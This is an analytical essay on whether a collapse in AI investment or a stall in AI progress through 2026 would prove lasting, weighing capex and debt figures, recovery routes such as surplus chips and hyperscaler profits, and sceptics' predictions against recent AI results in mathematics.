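# Would a collapse of the AI boom last, and what growth would follow if AI progress stalled?

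## What could end the AI boom, and what it means for a bust to be stable

The AI boom is the surge in spending on artificial intelligence, and in the abilities of AI models, that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies are buying chips and building data centres on an enormous scale, and the models have improved year after year. Either the spending or the progress could stop while the other continued, though talk of an "AI bubble" usually treats them as one thing. Whether a collapse would last depends heavily on which of them collapsed.

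In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, Goswami (2026) similarly separates whether AI works as a technology from whether today's bets on it pay off. Those questions are about usefulness and profit. The end of a boom is about whether funding continues and whether models keep improving, and a model can stay useful for decades without improving.

### The size of the boom

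Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Four of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of company reports (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is 84% more than the roughly $114 billion they spent a year earlier. They forecast $720–740 billion for all of 2026, up from roughly $250 billion in 2024.

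Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion of this year's total and Microsoft about $170 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and its other businesses accounted for the rest. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

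Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their profits. Over the twelve months to September 2026 the four companies had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. These three have turned to the bond market. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists this year's bond sales as about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, $25 billion for Meta and nothing for Microsoft. The total of $204 billion is about 28% of the four companies' forecast capex.

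That share is rough, because companies also sell bonds to pay off older debts and estimates of the sales differ. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives $228–296 billion for the four companies plus the cloud provider Oracle. Brill's figures, with Oracle's $25 billion, are at the bottom of that range. The top would raise the share to about 37%.

A good deal of borrowing also happens elsewhere. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company, often a joint venture, borrows to build a data centre, while the hyperscaler holds a minority stake and signs a long lease. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the US Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of purchase contracts, guarantees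 and leases that have not yet started at seven large technology firms. The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed cautions against comparing it directly with debt. Still, borrowing probably funds more of the construction than the bond sales alone suggest.

### The loop that drives it

The boom feeds itself, in four steps:

1. Investment buys compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models.
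2. Compute and research together produce better models.
3. Better models bring in paying customers, and they raise expectations of what the next models will earn.
4. Revenue and expectations bring in more investment.

Rivalry helps drive the loop. Goswami compares the hyperscalers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Falling behind in AI could destroy a company, while overspending would only cost it money, so each invests heavily whatever the others do.

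Each step can fail in its own way. Investment may not turn into compute on schedule because chips or buildings are late or there is too little electricity. Microsoft's delayed deliveries are a small example. Such a failure slows everything down even if no one has lost faith in AI.

Adding compute could stop improving models much, or the improvements could become too expensive. Costs might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that a person remains cheaper for most jobs. Governments could also keep additional compute from producing better models by restricting the training of new ones.

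How quickly better models bring in revenue depends on how fast organisations change the way they work. Goswami regards this as the tightest constraint on the cycle, since "adoption happens at human speed". Adoption is also hard to judge from outside, because some of the industry's revenue is its own money coming back. In September 2025 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Goswami cites an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that such circular deals could make up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that these deals make the real demand for AI hard to gauge. If the estimate is right, most of Nvidia's sales still come from ordinary customers, but the circular part would disappear in a bust, when the company would need it most.

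The last step of the loop, from revenue and expectations back to investment, can fail even when AI is selling well. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its shares fell almost 13% in a day because total revenue and earnings came in below forecasts and growth in its search business had slowed. In late September the Bank of England warned of a sharper market correction if worries about the pace of AI development or adoption lowered earnings forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Lenders can also pull back for reasons unrelated to AI. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds stood above 5.3% in October, the highest since 2002, largely because of war and energy prices. Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' cash flow after capex to reach about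 minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again only by 2029, so the loop would depend on willing lenders until then.

A break in one part of the boom tends to spread to the others, but at very different speeds. Share prices move in a day, while construction takes years. Meta, for example, has committed to leases on data centres in Louisiana and Texas that begin only in 2028 and 2029. Because of these lags, financial conditions and technical progress can diverge for a long time.

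### Four ways the two can combine

A **bust** is a sharp fall in AI investment that lasts several quarters or more, whatever happens to the technology. A bad month on the stock market doesn't qualify, and neither does a year of slower investment growth. In October 2026, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) described investors withdrawing some funding and asking for evidence of returns. That could turn into a bust or into the soft landing that Mathis also considers.

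A **stall** is a period of years in which new AI models are not meaningfully more capable than earlier ones. In a **slowdown**, models keep improving, but markedly more slowly than before. The two would be hard to tell apart in the early months.

| | Models keep improving | Models stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment holds up** | The boom goes on | Stall while money still flows |
| **Investment collapses** | Bust while models improve | Both fail |

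*The boom goes on.* In 2027 the hyperscalers spend their trillion dollars and rent out new capacity as fast as they can finish it. Each generation of models takes over work that the previous one couldn't do. The companies' plans assume this course.

*Bust while models improve.* Suppose Oracle, which owes $125 billion, misses a payment. Mark Malek, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, thinks that kind of trouble could spread through all of AI finance. Lenders pull back, and the hyperscalers halve their capex for two years. But the chips they bought in 2025 and 2026 keep running (Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years), and researchers keep finding better ways to use them. The models of 2029 are clearly better than those of 2026, though progress is probably slower than it would have been without the bust.

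*Stall while money still flows.* Suppose instead that by 2028 each new model costs several times as much to train as the last, and customers can hardly tell them apart. Banks, hospitals and software firms are still working the existing models into their business, so the cloud companies keep building to serve them. This is plausible given a projection by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by Goswami, that running models for users rather than training new ones would take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. But Goswami also says that companies are sizing much of the capacity now on order for uses that aren't yet widespread, such as large numbers of AI agents working on their own. If those uses needed better models than were available during a stall, the orders would shrink and the stall would turn into a bust as well.

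*Both fail.* A run of expensive new models disappoints. Analysts cut their revenue forecasts, share prices drop, and lenders charge more interest or refuse to lend. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Goswami describes as dependent on outside money, unlike the hyperscalers, cancel training runs and lay off researchers. With fewer people running fewer experiments, a way past the technical obstacle becomes harder to find, which makes this the most plausible trap of the four combinations.

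### AI-Fizzle, and what "stable" means

The usual name for a future in which AI disappoints, "AI-Fizzle", comes from *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. It describes five ways the technology might turn out. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial or computer revolution, with good results in Futurama and bad ones in AI-Dystopia. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AI no longer needs people to improve itself, and it then looks after humanity in Singularia and destroys it in Paperclipalypse.

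In the Fizzle world, AI replaces some jobs and makes others more productive, but it falls far short of what people had expected. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose promise remained mostly unrealised decades after the early excitement. They suggest two ways AI could fizzle. One is political, since many people blame nuclear power's disappointment more on politics and public opinion than on engineering. The other is the rising cost of better performance.

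The post borrows its form from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five possible worlds for a set of unsolved problems in mathematics and cryptography. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds can be the real one, and which one it is never changes. Aaronson and Barak point out that humanity could instead live in one of their AI worlds for a time and then move to another. Some later usage leaves out this possibility. The definition on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI's future, reserves "AI-Fizzle" for futures in which transformative AI is *never* created. Under that definition, nobody could ever confirm a fizzle, because transformative AI might still be created later.

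A **fizzle** is a stall that lasts long enough to keep AI's total effect below that of the industrial or computer revolution. A bust alone is not a fizzle, and neither is a long stall if the existing models turn out to have an effect that large anyway.

A **stable outcome** is one that persists once reached because no force inside it restarts rapid progress. A long stall isn't necessarily stable. If chips get cheaper and researchers keep testing new methods throughout a ten-year stall, it is unstable, because those developments will eventually end it. A stall is stable if the lack of progress drives away money, the lack of money drives away researchers, and their absence prevents further progress. Something from outside could still end a stable stall, such as a discovery in another field or a wartime government programme.

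The same test applies to a bust. After a crash, cheap data centres and continued demand for AI would help bring investment back, while lenders' losses and the breakup of research teams would delay it. A fizzle caused by high costs is stable only if costs stop falling, and one caused by politics lasts only as long as the political conditions behind it.

### The level from which a stall would start

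If AI progress stalled, AI would keep the abilities it already had, because a trained model is a file that can keep running on existing chips. The level AI has reached before a stall therefore matters, and in December 2026 it is far above that of 2023. AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

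In 2023, Aaronson and Barak listed AI that "can prove hard theorems" among the features of Futurama, the world of a full technological revolution, and AI can now do this. Running costs could also keep falling during a stall, which would open up uses that are too expensive today. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Organisations have also had little time to adapt to the newest models. Goswami reports that the bank JPMorgan had already raised its software engineers' productivity by 10–20% with a coding assistant, and that 78% of enterprises in a 2025 survey used AI in at least one part of their business, often with much weaker systems than those on sale now.

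A stall that began today might therefore never become a fizzle, if people spent the next twenty years putting existing models to work and the effect matched that of computers. But the models' abilities alone don't guarantee this, since nuclear reactors also worked and Aaronson and Barak still used them to illustrate a technology that fizzled.

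## The case that a bust would be temporary

A bust would wipe out a great deal of money, but the trained models, the research behind them and most of the chips would remain. People who expect a bust to be temporary think these would be enough to restart AI progress, with help from funders who don't need investors' approval. Such a recovery is possible in principle, and Brown, in *The Two AIs*, calls a bubble that bursts in 2027 "logically consistent" with the arrival by 2030 of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It is harder to say whether a recovery is likely, and the arguments for it vary a lot in quality.

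### Why a market crash might matter little

In *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a roughly 25% chance that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, would drop 20% within the next few years and stay down for six months. Mowshowitz predicted that most such drops would slow AI slightly but "not ultimately have much effect" on it, and that a financial crisis would have "at most modest effects on timelines" for the arrival of dangerously superhuman AI.

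A small change in investors' opinion can cause a large fall in AI share prices, because those prices include a bet on the small chance that AI will transform the economy. As an invented example, suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion if AI transformed the economy and $50 billion otherwise. If investors think the chance of transformation is 10%, the company is worth $145 billion. If they lower the chance to 5%, it is worth $97.5 billion, a third less, even though no model has got worse and no laboratory has closed.

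Mowshowitz allows that a fall might instead be justified because AI is slowing down. An online discussion, *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, argues that a burst can delay AI by taking away the money for training, and can also be evidence that AI is less promising than people thought. The burst is poor evidence of this if something else caused it, such as export controls on rare earths.

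Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, had similarly argued a year earlier that a crash would cause a "modest lengthening" of timelines. A 50% fall in AI shares might push back Todd's estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022, and in 2024 option prices implied about a 15% chance that they would fall by more than half within a year. Todd thought a single year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough to set off a sell-off. The ChatGPT boom came straight after the 2022 fall, which suggests that a slump can be brief, but the industry had far less capital spending to lose then than it does now.

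### Would investment fall with share prices?

A reader of Todd's post objected that a burst AI bubble could slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader argued that AI improves because compute and algorithms improve exponentially, which they do because investment and the number of researchers grow exponentially. A crash would interrupt the growth in investment and probably the inflow of researchers, so compute and algorithms would both advance more slowly. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, which suggests that money wasn't limiting the technology.

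Todd agreed with much of this. If investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down, Todd thought progress in AI capabilities would slow "a lot for that time". But share prices could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenue tends not to rise and fall with the economy. This outcome had seemed more plausible to Todd in 2024, when capital spending was much lower relative to revenue and less of it depended on debt.

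Todd also argued that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut made today might not have an effect for a couple of years. By then, further advances might have attracted new money. This argument made the reader think it less likely that falling investment and weaker capabilities would drive each other down far enough to slow AI significantly.

Todd accepts that a deep and lasting fall in investment would hurt, but argues that a stock market crash need not cause one. The timing point has some support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, and about two years for both a large expansion in Abilene, Texas, and a major upgrade to a chip factory. Leicht says in *Bubble Politics* that companies have mostly committed the funding for the next few years of construction.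 But the same lead times would delay a recovery. If companies started no new data centres for two years, the gap in supply would appear later and persist for some time after investment recovered.

A fall in share prices in autumn 2026 was a small test of whether capex follows them. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all signalled that week that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

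A bigger fall came on 5 November, two days after US voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. The Nasdaq closed 11.9% below its October record, and Nvidia lost 9.3% that day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The analyst Dan Ives still expected capex to "easily exceed $1 trillion in 2027" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). But he now expected capex *growth* to peak in 2027 rather than 2028 or 2029, and estimated that at least 10% of the 800–1,000 AI data centres planned in the US would be cancelled.

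These events fit Todd's claim, but the falls were much smaller than the crash Todd had in mind. And Ives lowered the forecast because of politics, so even "baked in" plans can change before the buildings exist.

### How a milder slowdown could prolong the boom

Some on Wall Street think a modest slowdown would be good for the boom. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes the market analyst Ed Yardeni, who sees three constraints on AI investment: nervous investors, scarce electricity and political opposition. In late October Yardeni called them "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". When money is harder to raise, companies choose their projects more carefully and build less that they will later regret, so any collapse would be smaller.

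Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argues that a slower buildout would reduce demand for chips and so make consumer electronics cheaper. Lower inflation would then relieve some of the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. That would presumably help AI companies too, because they now borrow so much.

Both arguments concern slower growth in investment, and they don't show that the industry would recover from a bust. Yardeni expects hyperscalers to keep their access to finance. The forecasts in Ma's article have five of them spending about $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, a plateau at a very high level. The outlook is worse for "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI compute and have borrowed heavily to build it. Their borrowing costs have risen sharply, and some may have to cut their investment.

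Yardeni also warned that shares could fall further if any of the constraints got worse, and the political one did within a week. If Ives is right about 2027, the result so far is the gentler path that Yardeni hoped for. That path would become rougher if customers began to disappoint as well. In early December, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, when the company had expected nearly 20% more. CoreWeave, a neocloud which supplies OpenAI, lost 12% of its value in a day. Shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic rose 4%, so investors weren't abandoning AI altogether.

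### Who could keep paying

Hyperscalers earn most of their money from established businesses such as search, advertising and office software. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a forum post, argues that these "cash cows" distinguish the AI boom from the dot-com boom, when most companies had no workable business to fall back on. It argues that if outside investors left, hyperscalers would use their own profits to keep building, and could rescue the AI developers that depend on them. For example, Microsoft might absorb OpenAI.

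Over the past year, the four largest hyperscalers together generated enough cash from their operations to cover their capex without new loans, before dividends and share buybacks. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest fiscal year, slightly more than it plans to spend on capex in 2026.

They could not pay for much growth from their own cash. By the third quarter, only Microsoft still covered its capex that way. Microsoft had sold no bonds this year by Brill's count, but it raised $25 billion from a bond sale in late October. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling new shares. Without outside money, capex would probably stop growing but need not collapse.

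Managers of a rich company may be willing to keep spending despite years of heavy losses, as Meta's have been with its virtual reality division. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, puts the division's costs since late 2020 at $83.2 billion, against revenue of $10.8 billion. Virtual reality still hasn't got far, and Stratechery suggests that many competing start-ups might have done better. A few hyperscalers could therefore keep AI funded through a bust, but with less progress per dollar than during the boom.

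Governments might also fund AI. If American companies cut back, China might continue, and fear of falling behind could then push the US government to pay for AI itself. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggests that either government could sponsor a project directly. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, notes that China's AI developers are either giants, like Baidu, or backed by giants such as Alibaba and Tencent. The US government already owns shares in the chipmaker Intel.

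This is the weakest part of the case. Porter admits to not following the economics of AI, and neither commenter points to a budget that would survive a bust. Rivalry also requires each side to keep believing that AI is worth winning. Leicht expects a burst bubble to damage that belief in Washington, where AI companies rely on officials for permits, favourable rules and large contracts. The November elections suggest that public support for data centres was fading even before any bust. Companies can build elsewhere, and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, says every hyperscaler is now considering it. That could get around local opposition, but it wouldn't replace lost funding.

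### Models and knowledge would survive

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. One or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but the foundation they build on would survive and keep growing, much as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

Existing models could still be used after a bust. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* puts open models a few months, or perhaps a year, behind the best closed ones. If every leading developer failed, other companies could buy chips and offer a slightly older service cheaply. The closed models would probably survive too, because creditors would rather sell valuable weights than delete them.

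Knowledge of how to build the next model is less secure, because much of it is in researchers' heads. Leicht thinks most of these people would stay in the field, since many are "missionaries not mercenaries", and expects developers to lose only a little talent. That is a judgement about character, and no long run of lay-offs has yet tested it. Even if existing models survived, someone would still have to pay to develop better ones.

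### Cheap surplus chips

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent writer on AI forecasting, suggested how that next effort might become affordable. The argument appears in a comment under *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), and Remmelt filled in some of the steps in reply:

1. AI developers can cut spending on training and research at short notice.
2. Data centres that run models for users cost much more, and their owners need years of use to earn the money back.
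3. If demand falls, the owners are left with more chips than customers. They still gain by renting a chip out at any price above the cost of running it.
4. Rents therefore drop towards the cost of electricity and operations.
5. Compute is the largest expense of AI developers, so their costs fall along with their funding.

Nesov concluded that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies and "might be a wash" for AI developers. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on compute and $4 billion on everything else, then loses 30% of its budget. If the price of compute halves, the developer can buy the same amount of compute for $3 billion and still afford everything else. Sequoia, a venture capital firm quoted by Remmelt, similarly predicted that cheap chips would harm investors and help start-ups. A commenter in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that cloud companies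 might also give idle chips to their own AI teams.

This argument is weak where it assumes that developers can cut back quickly, which was more realistic before they signed so many long contracts. According to Stratechery, OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion, mostly for computing infrastructure, when its reported revenue was only $13 billion. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes a February 2026 podcast in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A developer tied to boom-time prices doesn't benefit from cheap chips unless it can renegotiate. If it goes bankrupt, whoever rents the chips next gets the benefit, so its failure would not necessarily be bad for AI.

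A glut of chips is also far from certain. In 2025 Mowshowitz saw developers scrambling for every chip they could get, and rents rising even for older chips. If investors lost confidence while customers kept buying, compute would stay expensive, but revenue would keep coming in. Developers would therefore have either cheap chips or paying customers to limit the damage, though probably not the full benefit of both.

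Even in Nesov's scenario, the developer in the example only keeps the compute it already had, whereas the boom has given developers much more every year. Surplus chips could keep research going through a bust of a few years, until they wore out or became too costly to run, but they couldn't restore the yearly growth in compute.

### Researchers might try something else

Cheap chips could matter more if researchers used them to try new kinds of model. Remmelt, who wants tighter restrictions on AI companies, worries about this. During a boom, managers and investors press researchers to improve products based on large language models, but that pressure would ease after a crash. The remaining researchers might have concluded that making the same kind of model bigger no longer worked, and they would have cheap compute for testing other designs. One of these might need far less compute and data.

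This would help most in a stall, when current methods have stopped working and researchers have a reason to look for new ones. It's also the only one of these arguments that describes how to get past a technical obstacle, rather than how to survive until someone does.

But booms also fund unusual ideas. Stratechery's examples are Extropic, which is developing a chip that works with probabilities instead of ones and zeros, and Substrate, which is trying to build a new kind of chip-making machine. Stratechery doubts that such projects would get funding without the excitement around AI. Remmelt may be right that a bust would free researchers from commercial pressure, but it would also take money away from some of the alternatives.

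### A fizzle would need every route to stay shut

If these arguments are right, AI could recover from a bust in at least four ways: through leftover chips, hyperscalers' profits, government money or new methods. A bust would last only if all four failed for many years.

This argument is stronger if the routes would fail independently. If each has a 60% chance of staying shut for a decade and they are independent, the chance that all four stay shut is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If instead there is a 30% chance that a common cause shuts all four, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that all four stay shut rises to about 32%, even though each route's own chance is still 60%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the number of routes matters less than whether something could block them all together.

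If a crash began with high interest rates or a panic, the routes to recovery would be fairly independent of one another. Hyperscalers would still have search revenue, and the chips would still run. A lasting bust is a greater danger if models stop improving because each further gain costs far more than the last. Leftover chips would then produce little progress, and companies and governments would have less reason to spend. The main hope for recovery would be new methods.

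Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's scaling would take until about 2050. Cheap chips might help AI companies survive a crash lasting a few years, but they would not prevent a slowdown that long.

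## The case that a bust or stall would last

People who expect a collapse to last give three reasons, each of which implies a different outcome. Progress may depend on growth in money, chips and staff that no economy can sustain, in which case it would slow. Current models may lack something that more compute doesn't supply, in which case progress would stall. Or a crash may turn voters and lawmakers against AI for a long time, which could keep investment low even if the technology still worked.

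### A window that closes around 2030

AI has improved quickly because the resources behind it have multiplied. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, says that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025.

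If the trend in *Slowdown After 2028* continued, the largest training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Costs cannot grow that fast for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year.

80,000 Hours thinks chips are a tighter limit than money. TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already uses about half of its most advanced capacity. One more doubling of AI chip output would use the rest, and supply could then grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories, which need machines that only ASML makes. Chip output might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, total compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with three to five recently.

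Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. It might take five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so keeping a steady pace requires more and more researchers, and the supply of talented people is limited.

Investors' caution would add to the delay. Epoch AI expects companies to expand in steps, checking what each round of investment earns before paying for a bigger one. Each tenfold increase in compute also adds roughly a year to lead times. If recent trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch's adjusted estimate is about 2035.

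In *Slowdown After 2028*, training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2028, or about 2,000 in total. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, which is how the paper arrives at its date of about 2050. At a factor of 1.56 a year, it would take 17 years.

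A bust would do more damage near the end of this window than at the start. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* estimates that if the bubble burst, developers in 2031 might have as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. Making up that shortfall would take ten months if compute grew 3.55-fold a year, but more than three years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

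For the slowdown to last, AI must remain unable to pay for its own growth or do much of its own research, and neither is a safe assumption. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI developers have revenue of about $100 billion a year. If that kept tripling each year, as it has since 2022, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. Revenue in the trillions could pay for many more chip factories, since TSMC's capital spending over the past five years came to only $150 billion. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that AI tools have already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive.

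80,000 Hours puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years at roughly 40%, and the chance that it arrives later but before 2036 at 30%. The remaining 30% includes the possibility that the world looks fairly normal for decades. These numbers can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day", so they mainly show that the author takes all three futures seriously. OpenAI's recent revenue shortfall suggests that the trend could break.

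Even if the window closes, compute would keep growing. At 1.56 times a year, it would grow about 85-fold over a decade, and at 1.4 times a year, about 29-fold. The inputs argument therefore supports a long slowdown much better than it supports a stall.

### A method with something missing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that making language models bigger won't make them reliable. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, objects that the "scaling laws" describe how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that they are only patterns in past results, which could stop holding. Having models spend more computation on each answer had helped, but developers had mostly shown this in mathematics and coding, where they can mass-produce examples with verified answers. Marcus doubted that the method would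 work in the open-ended real world, and thought a trustworthy AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas".

The economist Servaas Storm went further in December 2025. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, gives four reasons why the boom must end in a crash. Three are practical:

- Revenue won't cover the cost of running the models.
- Chips become obsolete within two or three years, while the debts that paid for them remain.
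- Suppliers can't build data centres as fast as the plans require.

The fourth is that language models match patterns and have no proper model of the world, so they "still can't reason reliably and never will". Storm adds that models could get worse, because developers increasingly train them on AI-generated text and errors build up from one generation to the next.

A decade-long stall would require both that current methods lack something important and that nobody finds it for ten years. Marcus and Storm argue almost entirely for the first condition. Marcus urges investors to back other approaches, which makes little sense if none of them can work soon. Storm's "never" refers to general-purpose language models, and Storm expects some useful technology to survive the crash.

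Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January 2026 that AI might run into an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). That could cause a financial crash, since many investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace. But Bengio called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. In the same article, the data scientist David Bader is more worried about the method, and compares scaling up today's models to "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders".

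### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Results in mathematics contradicted Storm's claim about reasoning in less than a year. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

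OpenAI followed in October with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in compute. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them yet.

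Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that we can infer much from it about other fields. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the models for months. The models also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

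The point about guidance is weaker for the October results, because OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, far too many for anyone to spend months guiding the model through each one. The point about checking is stronger, because a developer can train a model on millions of mathematical problems only if a computer can mark the answers, and a computer can't mark a business strategy in the same way.

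A computer can check software only in part, since it can test a program but can't easily tell whether it is what the customer needed. The research organisation METR measures AI's time horizon, mostly on programming, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The best models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take people more than 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, the limit falls to about three hours.

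Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered a bet on a list of things that AI would not do by 2029. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on a similar list with an earlier deadline. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, returns to a prediction from 2023 that no developer can keep a technical lead because all of them use similar methods, and that price wars will eliminate profits.

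| Sceptical prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models will never reason reliably (Storm) | Overtaken in mathematics, open where answers are hard to check |
| Progress in coding is tailing off (Storm) | Overtaken: METR's time horizon is growing faster than before 2024 |
| AI won't turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check (Marcus and Wadhwa) | Largely overtaken: 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs |
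| AI won't make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help (Marcus and Brundage) | Close to overtaken in mathematics, standing in the experimental sciences |
| AI won't reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description (Marcus and Wadhwa) | Standing, because reliability still falls sharply on long tasks |
| AI won't work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen (Marcus and Wadhwa) | Standing, because robotics lags behind |
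| Price wars will keep AI developers from making lasting profits (Marcus) | Standing so far, despite very fast growth in revenue |

Marcus's claim that pure scaling has failed is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours says that bigger initial training runs still work, and that a much larger run is the leading explanation for the unusually strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model. Marcus instead credits symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview, he says that AI companies have quietly added these methods to products such as the programming tool Claude Code. If Marcus is right, developers found part of what pure scaling lacked within a few years of the first warnings. That is evidence against a long stall, at least while research money is plentiful.

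### The plateau that could still happen

The predictions still standing mostly concern work that is hard to check, has to be very reliable or takes place in the physical world. 80,000 Hours uses this pattern to build the strongest current case for a plateau, although its author thinks the case is probably wrong:

1. AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding.
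2. It remains poor at long, messy tasks that depend on a lot of context, because developers can't quickly mark the answers and so can't train it well.
3. Most office jobs contain a lot of such work, so people remain the bottleneck.
4. Once AI has taken over the well-defined tasks, its revenue stops growing.
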